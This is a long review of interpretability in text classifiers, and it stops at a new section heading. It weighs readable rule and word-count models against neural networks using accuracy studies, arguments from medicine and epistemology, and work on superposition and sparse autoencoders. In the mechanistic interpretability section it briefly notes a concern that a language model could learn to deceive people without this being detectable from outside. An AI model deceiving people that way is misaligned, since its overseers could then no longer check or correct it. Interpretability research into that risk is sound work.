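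Another approach is to classify through named concepts. A classifier for customer messages might first check whether the writer asks for money back, mentions a deadline, or refers to an earlier complaint. A short rule then marks the message as urgent if at least two answers are yes. Anyone who disputes the label can check the answers against the message. But recognising a request for money back in any wording is itself a text classification task, and usually a neural network has to do it. People can then read how the answers led to the label, but not why the network gave those answers. If developers train both stages together on the final label, the network's score for "asks for money back" may also carry other information that helps to predict urgency. Developers can limit this by training the concept stage on its own labels and passing only yes or no to the rule.

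Rudin and colleagues built an image classifier along similar lines. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical blue jay's head, and adds up the weighted similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network they started from, though a network still computes the similarities.

Language models have also made rules easier to write, saving much of the labour that made systems like Construe expensive. A developer can give a model some labelled messages, ask for a program that sorts them, and run the program without the model. People can read, test and correct the program. They may not know how the model arrived at a rule, but that doesn't affect what the rule does. Rules that look for particular words are still fragile, however, and a model can easily write a thousand of them, which would be hard for people to read.

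People can also evade rules that they can read. Rudin answers that a system people can game is usually badly designed. If a credit score measured creditworthiness properly, people could raise it only by becoming more creditworthy. That answer doesn't work for spam, because a spammer can avoid the listed words without making the email more honest. A company can keep a readable filter secret and still benefit from reading it, but then the people it affects can't read it.

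### Whether simple models are readable

Zachary Lipton had already questioned whether simple models are as interpretable as people assume. In a 2015 KDnuggets article, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, he asked whether a few prominent features could faithfully describe a linear model that spreads its evidence over a million of them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three things people may mean when they call a model transparent.

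- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model and work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Researchers still use these tests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can step through them.

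A linear classifier with 50,000 word weights fails the first test as a whole, but a single prediction is more manageable because it uses only the weights of the words in the text. A 200-word review involves at most 200 weights, which a patient person could add up. Lipton makes a similar distinction for decision trees, where the path to one label can be short even if the tree is huge.

Individual weights are harder to understand than they seem, because each depends on which other features the model has. In Lipton's example, a diabetes model may give little weight to sugar intake once it also has blood glucose levels. Similarly, if "San" and "Francisco" always occur together in the training texts, weights of 1 and 1 give the same scores as weights of 5 and −3. Training usually penalises large weights, which favours 1 and 1, but neither number measures how much its word matters.

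The usual preparation of text also makes simple classifiers harder to read. Most of them use TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count in a text by a measure of its rarity. In its basic form, the measure is the logarithm of the number of training texts divided by the number that contain the word. If 10 of 1,000 reviews contain "refund", each occurrence counts for 4.6. If 900 contain "film", each occurrence counts for about 0.1. A reader needs these factors as well as the weights. Common software then rescales the numbers for each text to make their squares add up to one, so adding a neutral word shrinks the contribution of every other word.

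Many versions also count fragments of words, which helps with inflected forms and compounds. If the fragments are three to five characters long, "refund" becomes nine features, one of which is "fun". If a product review classifier has learned a positive weight for "fun", the word "refund" will make a review score as more positive unless the other fragments outweigh it.

In the German study of nuclear waste statements, the TF-IDF features were all fragments of two or three characters. The most accurate classifier that Zschache and Hartwig tested was also linear, but its inputs were 768 numbers that a pretrained network had computed from each statement. Lipton describes this trade, in which developers keep the model simple by using features that nobody can interpret. The table applies his three tests to five kinds of classifier.

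| Classifier | Can a person step through it? | Do its parts have clear meanings? | Do people understand its training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten list of four rules | Yes | Yes | It has none |
| Linear, 50,000 word weights | One text at a time | Mostly | Yes |
| Linear, on 768 numbers from a network | No | No | Only the last step |
| Network A, if trained | Yes | Yes, after some work | No |
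| BERT | No | No | No |

Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently readable, and that a compact network can be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list. Rudin could accept this, because she defends models with deliberate limits, such as few features, rather than whole families. She complains that common tree algorithms may use 200 conditions where 5 would do. Neither shows whether a text classifier that passes Lipton's tests can be accurate enough. Recent comparisons only partly answer this, because their simple models are large word-count classifiers, not short lists.

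### The price in accuracy

Kanatov and colleagues ran one of the more careful comparisons, in which classifiers sorted bug reports for Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, into four levels of severity. They measured macro-F1, which combines the share of a class's texts that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class, then averages the result over the classes. Logistic regression, using 20,000 words and short phrases as features, scored 0.489 after training on 12,800 reports. CodeBERT, an encoder with 125 million weights, scored 0.518 after training on 16,000 reports. Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, scored 0.526 after fine-tuning on the same 16,000.

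Prompting did much worse than any of these. Given only instructions, Llama 3 and another language model, Qwen 2.5, scored 0.305 and 0.321. Some of their errors may be formatting errors, because the scoring program recorded "minor" whenever it found no valid label in the answer. Repeated reports also raised the simple model's score slightly. About 8% of the test reports repeated a training report, and without them logistic regression falls to 0.474 while Llama 3 stays at 0.524. All the scores are low partly because the labels are unreliable. An earlier study found that about half of the duplicate reports of the same bug had different severity labels.

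*Baszta* (2026) reports a similar gap for a classifier of harmful Polish messages. On text like the training data, logistic regression with TF-IDF scored 0.868 and a fine-tuned encoder scored 0.911. On text from a different source, their scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. The logistic regression counted character fragments as well as words and trained in seconds on an ordinary processor.

In November 2026, two studies from Intel found that a word-count model could match or beat an encoder. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained both models on the same examples and tested them on 1,065 new ones. The tasks included sorting support messages by topic, rating their urgency and routing them to a department. The encoder, Laya, has about 395 million weights. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

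| Training examples | Logistic regression | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 52.6 | 74.3 |
| 564 | 71.3 | 79.8 |
| 1,413 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| 2,108 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| 2,818 | 85.9 | 86.9 |

With all the examples, the encoder's lead is 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 3.4, so the study does not establish which model is better. But the setting favoured the simple model. A language model wrote every message, and the researchers kept a message only if a second pass, without access to the intended label, assigned the same one, which removed many ambiguous texts. The test messages also came from the same source as the training messages, so their vocabulary was similar.

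One task also accounts for much of the result. About a third of the test messages came from a multilingual task, on which logistic regression got 78% right and the encoder, which was pretrained on English, got 74%. The study's figures imply accuracies of about 93% for the encoder and 90% for logistic regression on the remaining tasks.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, report that word-count models clearly outperformed a fine-tuned encoder over six tasks, getting 89.9% right compared with 84.2%. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The word-count models had 1,707 multilingual training examples, compared with the encoder's 399, and 443 examples of a personnel task on which the encoder had no training. On the other four tasks, the encoder did better, getting about 92% right compared with about 88% for the word-count models. The study shares its encoder, training data and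 first author with the one by Khan and Misri, so it is not independent confirmation. The word-count models' advantage in size and speed is clearer. One took up 2.3 megabytes and needed 1.2 milliseconds per text, while the encoder took up 804 megabytes and needed 132 milliseconds.

Once there are a few thousand examples, then, an encoder's advantage on familiar text is around three or four points in all these studies, although they use different measures. That is a modest loss to accept for a readable classifier, but the simple models that come this close are not always readable. Those in *Baszta* and both Intel studies used character fragments. The Eclipse model did not, but it had 20,000 features. A short rule list or scoring system would probably trail the encoder by more.

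Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. An opaque model that scores three points higher might be exempt from such a rule. Her weaker proposal, which would suit text better, would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. The people responsible could then judge whether the difference in accuracy justifies using a model they can't read.

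Prompted language models are a weaker alternative when labelled examples are available. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with fine-tuned encoders on four standard data sets with 25,000 to 560,000 training texts. The encoders were competitive and often better, and they cost a tenth to a hundredth as much. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), on reports of political conflict, the best prompted commercial model scored 65.9% and the weakest fine-tuned model 72.9%. Neither comparison included a word-count model. The prompted models in all these studies are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

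### Where networks keep a wide lead

The gap is widest when labelled examples are scarce. With 143 examples, Khan and Misri's encoder led by more than 20 points. Most of that lead came from its earlier training, since it already got 69.4% right before it was trained on any of the examples. A word-count model has no earlier training, so if "refund" is in the training texts and "reimbursement" isn't, "reimbursement" contributes nothing to the score, although character fragments can help with related forms such as "refunded". A pretrained encoder's earlier training texts usually include both words many times in similar contexts, and it gives them similar vectors.

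Wrong labels also hurt the simple model more than the encoder. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the training labels at random, logistic regression lost 6.9 points and the encoder lost 3.4. At 40%, logistic regression lost 19.5 points and the encoder lost 8.7.

Nobody can train a word-count model without labelled examples, so the choice is then between handwritten rules and a prompted language model. How well prompting works depends on the labels. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, which most people understand without instructions. Most of the prompted models did worse than the encoder on genre and topic, where the correct label depends on detailed guidelines.

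Networks should also handle negation and context better, because the meaning there lies in combinations of words. A feature for "not good" does not cover "not very good" or "not, as I had hoped, good". With a vocabulary of 30,000 words there are 900 million possible ordered pairs, and nearly all of them are missing from any training set. The measured evidence for this advantage is weaker than the theoretical case. On a group of tasks that included negation, the encoder in Khan and Misri's study got 97% right and logistic regression got 93%, but the group had only 42 test messages, so the difference is about two messages. The group also included long, untidy messages and messages about customers leaving that contained no ultimatum.

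People can repair some of these weaknesses by hand. An old remedy for negation marks every word between "not" and the next punctuation mark, so that the "good" in "not very good" counts as a different feature from an ordinary "good". Rudin argues that reading the results and then improving the data can matter more than small differences between algorithms. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records that included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the researchers read the models, found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and reprocessed it. Reading a model can also reveal a pattern that would be dangerous to act on, such as the lower risk of death that a pneumonia model assigned to patients with asthma. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons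 used word-count models trained on fixed data sets, so they do not measure how much such revisions would help.

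## The view that a reliable classifier needs no explanation

Someone who only wants correct labels has little reason to give up even three or four points of accuracy for a classifier that people can read. On this view, people should trust a classifier if careful tests show that it is usually right, even if no one can explain how it works.

### Judging models by their predictions

The statistician Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) is a classic statement of this view. Breiman pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a formula for the inside of the box, fitted it to their data and drew conclusions from the result. He objected that these conclusions apply to nature only if the formula fits, and that the usual checks were bad at detecting a poor fit. In his simulation with seven variables, standard tests rejected a straight-line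 formula only when the true relationship was extremely curved. He preferred to treat the inside of the box as unknown, use any algorithm that predicted well, and measure its accuracy on data held back from training.

Breiman had worked this way as a consultant. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he built a decision tree that used measurements of a chemical compound to tell whether it contained chlorine. It was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. He also tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles a day ahead. He fitted a model to five years of data and tested it on the next two. The project failed because the model gave too many false alarms. The test was enough to reject the model, without anyone needing to understand the chemistry of smog.

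Breiman accepted that accurate models are usually harder to interpret. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own method, in which many partly random trees vote, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On one letter recognition task, a forest mislabelled 3.4% of the test cases, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. He still valued understanding, but his advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

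Rudin's term "Rashomon set" goes back to Breiman, who drew a less encouraging lesson than Rudin did from the variety of equally good models. He trained a small network 100 times on the same data, with new starting weights each time, and got 32 different solutions with about the same test error. Each gave a different picture of the data, so a researcher who reads one good model may learn little about the world. Reading a rule list can still show why it blocked a message, because that question is about the list itself.

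Breiman's approach assumes that the training data and future cases are independent random draws from the same source. Chemical compounds come close to meeting this assumption, but email does not, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter.

### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended a similar standard for medical AI. His argument has five steps.

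1. People expect experts to explain their decisions because some experts can. A structural engineer can calculate why a bridge will hold, since the causes involved are well understood.
2. Medicine often lacks such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods.
3. Where causal knowledge is patchy, plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials refuted the theory. Researchers also expected beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped a trial early because the people who took them had more cancer and more deaths.
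4. Careful testing is therefore better evidence than an explanation that a treatment works, and the same is true of a system that diagnoses or predicts.
5. A less accurate system misses more illness or causes more unnecessary tests. Choosing it because it is readable harms patients, unless readability brings them some larger benefit.

London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes the phrase and uses it against him.

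He also argues that the pneumonia model correctly predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. It would be a mistake to use the model to decide who needs care, which is a different task. Similarly, suppose a company's senior staff answer every message that mentions a lawyer, and these customers rarely leave. A text classifier trained to predict which customers will leave would correctly label such messages "low risk", but it would be foolish to answer them last. London recommends using a system only for the decision it was tested on. This works if people keep to the tested use, but when they don't, reading the model is one of the few ways to notice the problem in advance.

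London asks for much more than a good test score. Developers should name the decision a system is for, just as regulators name the conditions a drug may treat. They should test it on several data sets that reflect the places where people will use it, and look for conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. Before doctors adopt it, a trial should compare it with current practice and measure the effect on patients, and checks should continue after adoption. The comparisons of text classifiers described earlier fall well short of this. They measured agreement with existing labels, mostly on texts from the same source as the training texts, and did not measure the effects on the people concerned.

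### Justified belief without inspection

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, provide a philosophical theory for this position, which they call computational reliabilism. Their problem was how scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation that has too many steps for anyone to check. They adapted a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version:

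If S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified.

The same argument applies if we replace the simulation with a spam filter. If the filter is reliable, a person who believes an email is spam because of its label has a justified belief, even if they don't know what the filter responded to. Goldman compared reliable processes to a reliable espresso machine. When such a machine makes a good cup, the next cup is likely to be good too, which isn't true of an unreliable machine that made a good cup by luck.

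On Goldman's theory, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody needs evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek also require anyone who relies on a method for showing that a simulation is reliable to have reasons to trust that method too. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. The evidence that an algorithm is reliable comes from "reliability indicators", which are facts about how people built, tested and used it. These facts can be established without tracing how the algorithm reached a particular output. The table applies the indicators from both works to a spam filter. The last two rows were added in the 2025 paper.

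| Indicator | Evidence for a spam filter |
|---|---|
| Verification | The program in use gives the same scores as the design that the developers specified |
| Validation | The labels match recipients' own judgements on recent email that was not in the training data |
| Robustness | Filters with quite different designs agree on the labels |
| History of use | Filters of this type have worked for years, and the developers have tested for their known failures |
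| Expert knowledge | People who know email fraud chose the data and the labels |
| Fit with other knowledge | Blocked emails often come from addresses or link to sites that investigators have tied to fraud |
| Scrutiny by others | Outsiders repeat the tests, users report mistakes and the developers respond |

Agreement between filters is weak evidence if they all learned from the same emails. Networks A and B, for example, agree on all four short reviews but disagree on other texts. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak indicator by itself. Durán also acknowledges that the theory has no rule for how much evidence is enough or what to do when indicators conflict. Two people could therefore agree on every row of the table but disagree about whether the filter is reliable.

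Durán does not think accuracy is enough to justify believing a classifier's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its performance fell to chance, so it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either. A classifier that labelled job applicants "honest" or "dishonest" from their cover letters would face the same objection, however well it scored. Recognising the problem requires knowing what the inputs and labels are, but not what the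 weights do.

### The comparison with human judges

People can't fully report how they make decisions either. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite John Zerilli and co-authors, who observe that people are often wrong about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. London similarly argues that when a patient differs from the people in the trials, the doctor relies on associations that colleagues can't inspect. Classifiers are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run one on 10,000 old cases overnight without fatigue or memory of the cases affecting the results.

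Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, replies that human experts can answer questions about why they treated two similar cases differently. He adds that they make far fewer decisions than a widely used system, so their mistakes don't spread as far. His point about questions is less convincing if experts often invent their answers.

But a reason can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how someone reached a decision. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. Suppose a moderator removes a post and gives as the reason that it threatens a named person. The moderator may be wrong about their own motives, but anyone can check whether the post contains a threat and whether the moderator treats the next threat the same way.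 The comparison with humans is a good argument against demanding that classifiers be more transparent than brains, but it doesn't remove the need for the justifications we expect from people when a decision is serious.

### What perfect performance would take

Schlegel and colleagues concede that understanding a classifier matters less when the data fully represent a well-defined task and the classifier solves that task perfectly. They think synthetic data, which a program generates, can be fully representative, but that data for many real text tasks can't, because language is "dynamic and compositional".

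A task is well defined only if every text has one correct label. Experts could file the story about Gillespie's funeral in four different ways, and about half of the duplicate bug reports had conflicting severity labels. On tasks like these, a classifier can at best agree perfectly with one set of annotators.

"Fully representative" could mean that the data contain every text the classifier will ever be given. If the four short reviews were the only texts ever written, networks A and B would both be perfect, and it would not matter to users that B ignores "good". But language is compositional, meaning people make new sentences by combining familiar parts. A sentence pattern with eight gaps and 20 sensible words for each gap allows 25.6 billion sentences, nearly eight times the number of words in BERT's pretraining data.

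On a more modest reading, the classifier need only be tested on a random sample of the texts it will be used on, as Breiman assumed. If it makes no mistakes on n random texts, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 texts the limit is 0.3%, so a classifier that handles a million texts a day could still get 3,000 wrong. These mistakes might all involve a rare construction that the sample missed. Language also changes, and a sample taken now cannot include next year's texts.

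However, neither Breiman nor London requires a classifier to be perfect. London compares a system with the best available alternative, so by his standard it can be right to use a filter that makes mistakes. Both arguments depend on future texts being like the tested ones. When they aren't, text classifiers can lose much of their accuracy, as the two Polish classifiers did.

### Reliable for whom, and for how long

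A classifier that is reliable overall can be unreliable for some of the people it affects. Hatherley objects to computational reliabilism on the grounds that a classifier's reliability depends on which group of cases one measures, and that there may be no obvious reason to choose one group over another. Suppose a spam filter blocks 3,966 emails, of which six are legitimate, so 99.8% of the blocked emails are spam. Suppose also that 25 of the blocked emails are in Portuguese and that five of these are legitimate, so only 80% of the blocked Portuguese emails are spam. Whether someone is justified in believing that a blocked Portuguese email is spam then depends on which percentage we use. The narrower group seems the better guide here, but if we keep narrowing it, we will soon have too few emails to measure reliability.

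Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It was successful on the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results came close to the judgement of local doctors.

Reliability can also change when developers update a classifier, for example by retraining it on recent texts. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't tell by inspection why the current version gives an input a different output from an earlier version. Two copies of a system can start to give different outputs if different organisations update them on their own data.

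An update can make a classifier more accurate overall and still mislead its users. Suppose version 1 labels 950 of 1,000 messages correctly. Version 2 corrects 30 of its 50 mistakes but mislabels 20 messages that version 1 got right. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but people who had learned to trust the classifier on messages like those 20 will now be misled. The compatibility score measures this as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps, here 930 out of 950, or 97.9%. Hatherley cites research in which updates disrupted users' sense of when to rely on a system, and users and system together performed much worse until the users adjusted.

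This is a good reason to tell users about updates and to test for compatibility, which developers can do without understanding either version. It is a weaker reason to demand explanations because, as Hatherley points out, the usual explanations describe only the current version, so they don't show what has changed. Readable classifiers have an advantage here, because a person can compare the old rules with the new ones.

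### Reasons for the people affected

A rejected job applicant gains little from hearing that the classifier is right 98% of the time, since the same figure applies to the people it rejected by mistake. A human reviewer can correct a wrong label without knowing anything about the classifier. But the applicant will find it hard to argue for a different result without knowing the reason for the first one, and EU law gives some people a right to an explanation.

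An organisation may also have its own motives for keeping a system opaque. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations that make such decisions are supposed to act for the public but can use secrecy to hide bias or careless design. Under their proposal, an organisation would have to disclose more if error rates showed that its mistakes fell mainly on one social group, or mainly in one direction, such as rejecting good applicants, unless it could justify the pattern. They argue that an organisation can make useful disclosures even about an algorithm nobody can interpret, for example about its training data and main design choices.

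A system that Amazon developed to screen CVs systematically disadvantaged women. Amazon discovered this by testing the system, so tests can expose such a fault if someone looks for it. But a test that takes past hiring decisions as the correct answers would give a classifier a higher score for copying the bias in them.

Hatherley and colleagues defend readable models even in medicine. They grant that the comparison with aspirin is a powerful argument against rejecting all opaque systems, but they object that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because the result also depends on how doctors use its output. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted an AI system mainly to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. For that purpose, seeing why the system picked an area may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. Doctors may also avoid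 an accurate system because they don't understand it, which would keep patients from benefiting.

A less accurate classifier could lead to better final decisions if its users can spot its mistakes. Suppose an opaque classifier is right 95% of the time and its users can't tell which labels are wrong. A readable one is right 92% of the time, but its users correct half of its mistakes and don't overturn any correct labels. The final decisions are then right 95% of the time with the opaque classifier and 96% with the readable one. Whether people catch that many mistakes is an empirical question. London could accept this result, since he wants trials that measure the effect on patients and not just accuracy. His disagreement with Hatherley and colleagues is mostly about what such trials would find.

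Hatherley and colleagues also report a study in which members of the public were less likely to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. London's argument may therefore be more persuasive in medicine than for decisions about jobs or online posts.

### When a track record is enough

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) argues that opacity hinders some scientific aims but not others. His example is cancer genomics. To explain how a cancer develops, a biologist has to match the parts of a model to genes and processes in the cell, which is not possible with a large, opaque model. But a biologist who wants to sort tumours into types can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements without interpreting the model's parts.

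Counting texts is an aim of the second sort. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a million news articles is about immigration. The classifier finds 90% of the articles that are and wrongly picks out 5% of those that aren't. If it labels 20% of the collection "immigration", the researcher can correct for its mistakes:

true share = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 17.6%

This requires only the two error rates, provided they hold for the articles in question. To compare two newspapers, the researcher would need to measure the rates separately for each.

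Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, also think that scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its internal workings, but they set conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of possibilities, and researchers must keep track of the biases their choices introduce. Researchers should first try the method where other methods have given answers, and trust it only where there are independent checks. In one of their examples, a network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different simulation. For the news articles, these conditions would mean training on many newspapers and having people label a sample of articles from each new one.

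A track record is usually enough for a spam filter too. Most mistakes do little harm, recipients can look for them in the spam folder, and developers can keep testing the filter on new email. For other purposes, even an excellent record is not enough. A track record may show a developer that a classifier often mislabels complaints written in dialect, but not which words cause the problem or how to fix it. Nor does it give a rejected applicant a reason or show a linguist what makes a sentence sarcastic, even if the classifier always recognises sarcasm.

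Ratti adds that a tool can change what its users want to know. Molecular biologists have traditionally tried to explain how diseases work. Opaque models are better at classifying than at explaining, so a field that relies on them may come to care more about classification. People who study texts could likewise start counting the articles with a given label, because a classifier makes that easy, and lose interest in what those articles have in common.

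## The view that the computation can be read with better tools

Someone might still learn what sarcastic sentences have in common by reading the computation of a network that recognises them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and activations to try to work out what algorithm it carries out. They think networks look opaque because the tools for reading them are poor, and that better tools could make them readable.

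*On optimism for interpretability*, by Goodfire, a startup that builds such tools, gives the general case for this view. It points out that researchers have already found interpretable "circuits", groups of connected parts that carry out a recognisable step. Researchers also have unusually good access to what they study, since they can record every activation, switch off any unit and try any input. *The Beauty of Something Grown* contrasts this with biology, where getting the information is a major obstacle.

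Most of this research is on image networks and large language models, not text classifiers. Part of the motive is safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a language model could learn during training to deceive people, without anyone intending it, and that this would be hard to detect from outside.

### Why single units looked unreadable

The obvious way to read a network is one unit (or "neuron") at a time. Around 2020, a group that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah tried this on InceptionV1, an image recognition network that Google researchers built in 2014. Some units were easy to read. *Curve detectors* describes units that respond to curves at a particular angle. The researchers looked at images that activated these units both weakly and strongly, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

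Other units seemed to make no sense. The best known, unit 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, nobody could find a shared feature of cats and cars that would explain this. Researchers call such units "polysemantic", or having several meanings. Language models have them too. One unit in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

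The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that a network with 1,000 units could hold at most 1,000 concepts if each unit stood for one concept. That is far too few for most tasks, but a network can hold more if each concept is a combination of activations across several units.

Two units can store three concepts. Suppose their activations can be negative as well as positive, and the network stores "football" as (1, 0), "cookery" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" as (−0.5, −0.87). If we draw these pairs as arrows from the centre of a circle, the three arrows are equally far apart. A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's pair, adding the two products and setting any negative total to zero. The table gives the rounded results.

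| Subject of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Football" | "Cookery" | "Tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cookery | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Football and cookery | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can recover any concept that occurs alone. When two occur together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. This matters little if the concepts are rare. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in about three texts in 10,000. If each occurred in half of all texts, two or more would occur together half the time, too often for the scheme to be useful.

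Unit 2 is positive for cookery, negative for tax and zero for football, so it is hard to make sense of on its own. The classifier represents these concepts as directions in the space of activations that don't line up with the units.

Units can also have several meanings without superposition. A network could store three concepts in three units and still represent each concept as a mixture of all three units. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* therefore distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which is when a unit has several meanings. In a preliminary report, Lecomte shows that mixed units can arise incidentally during training, not only because concepts outnumber units, so a mixed unit is weak evidence for superposition.

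### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition makes a classifier's computation hard to read, the remedy is to find the directions in its activations that represent individual features. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on those activations.

1. Researchers run the original network on a large number of texts and record the activations at one layer. For BERT this gives 768 numbers per token, which we can call x.
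2. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of features, often many thousands. Each feature is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, passed through ReLU, so it is either zero or positive.
3. It then tries to rebuild x. Every feature has a direction, which is a list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get an approximation x̂.
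4. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂, plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The second term makes the list "sparse", because each active feature adds to the penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty with tiny strengths and huge directions.
5. People, or a language model, look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.
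6. To check the name, researchers turn the feature up or down inside the original network and see whether its output changes as expected.

The penalty in step 4 lets the autoencoder find the three concepts in the example above. For the cookery text, x is (−0.5, 0.87). A feature that points in the "cookery" direction rebuilds this exactly at a strength of 1. Features that point along the units can rebuild it too, but they need strengths of 0.5 for "unit 1 negative" and 0.87 for "unit 2 positive", a total of 1.37. Training favours the concept direction because it has a lower penalty.

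This worked well at first. On a small language model, researchers judged the features substantially more interpretable than single units. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet, a commercial language model, and found millions of features. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) lists features for cities, people, chemical elements and programming syntax. Features for Alcatraz and the 1906 earthquake were near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts that when the researchers amplified the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge even where it was irrelevant. This experiment is better evidence than a list of matching texts, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

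### Doubts about the features

The same penalty can also produce features that the network doesn't have. Suppose many texts are about both football and cookery, such as recipes for match days, and their activations are (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can rebuild this from "football" and "cookery", each at a strength of 1, for a total strength of 2. An extra feature that points at (0.5, 0.87) needs a strength of only 1. A large enough autoencoder will therefore tend to add a "match-day food" feature, although the network stores only the two separate concepts. The features it finds depend partly on how many the researchers allow and which texts they use.

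By 2024 and 2025 the early confidence had faded. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that many features were less specific than their names suggested. A feature named "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. When researchers used features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well or better. *Methodological disaster zone* also reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for such methods, and criticizes their training for relying more on intuition than on established rules.

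A more basic worry is that sparse autoencoders can find sensible features in networks that have learned nothing. When researchers trained them on language models with random weights, the resulting features often scored about the same on the usual summary measures as those from a trained model. One possible reason is that the structure comes from the text. Words about cooking tend to occur together, and random layers preserve much of that pattern, so an autoencoder can find a "cooking" feature in a network that has never used the concept. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but the fact that a feature makes sense to a reader isn't enough to show that it was learned. Researchers also need to compare it with what the same method finds in an untrained network.

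Nobody knows how complete the list of features is, either. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2024 that they had no estimate of how many features the model had and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all. Finding all of them might take more computing power than training the model. Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has said that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

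### Rereading the cat-and-car unit

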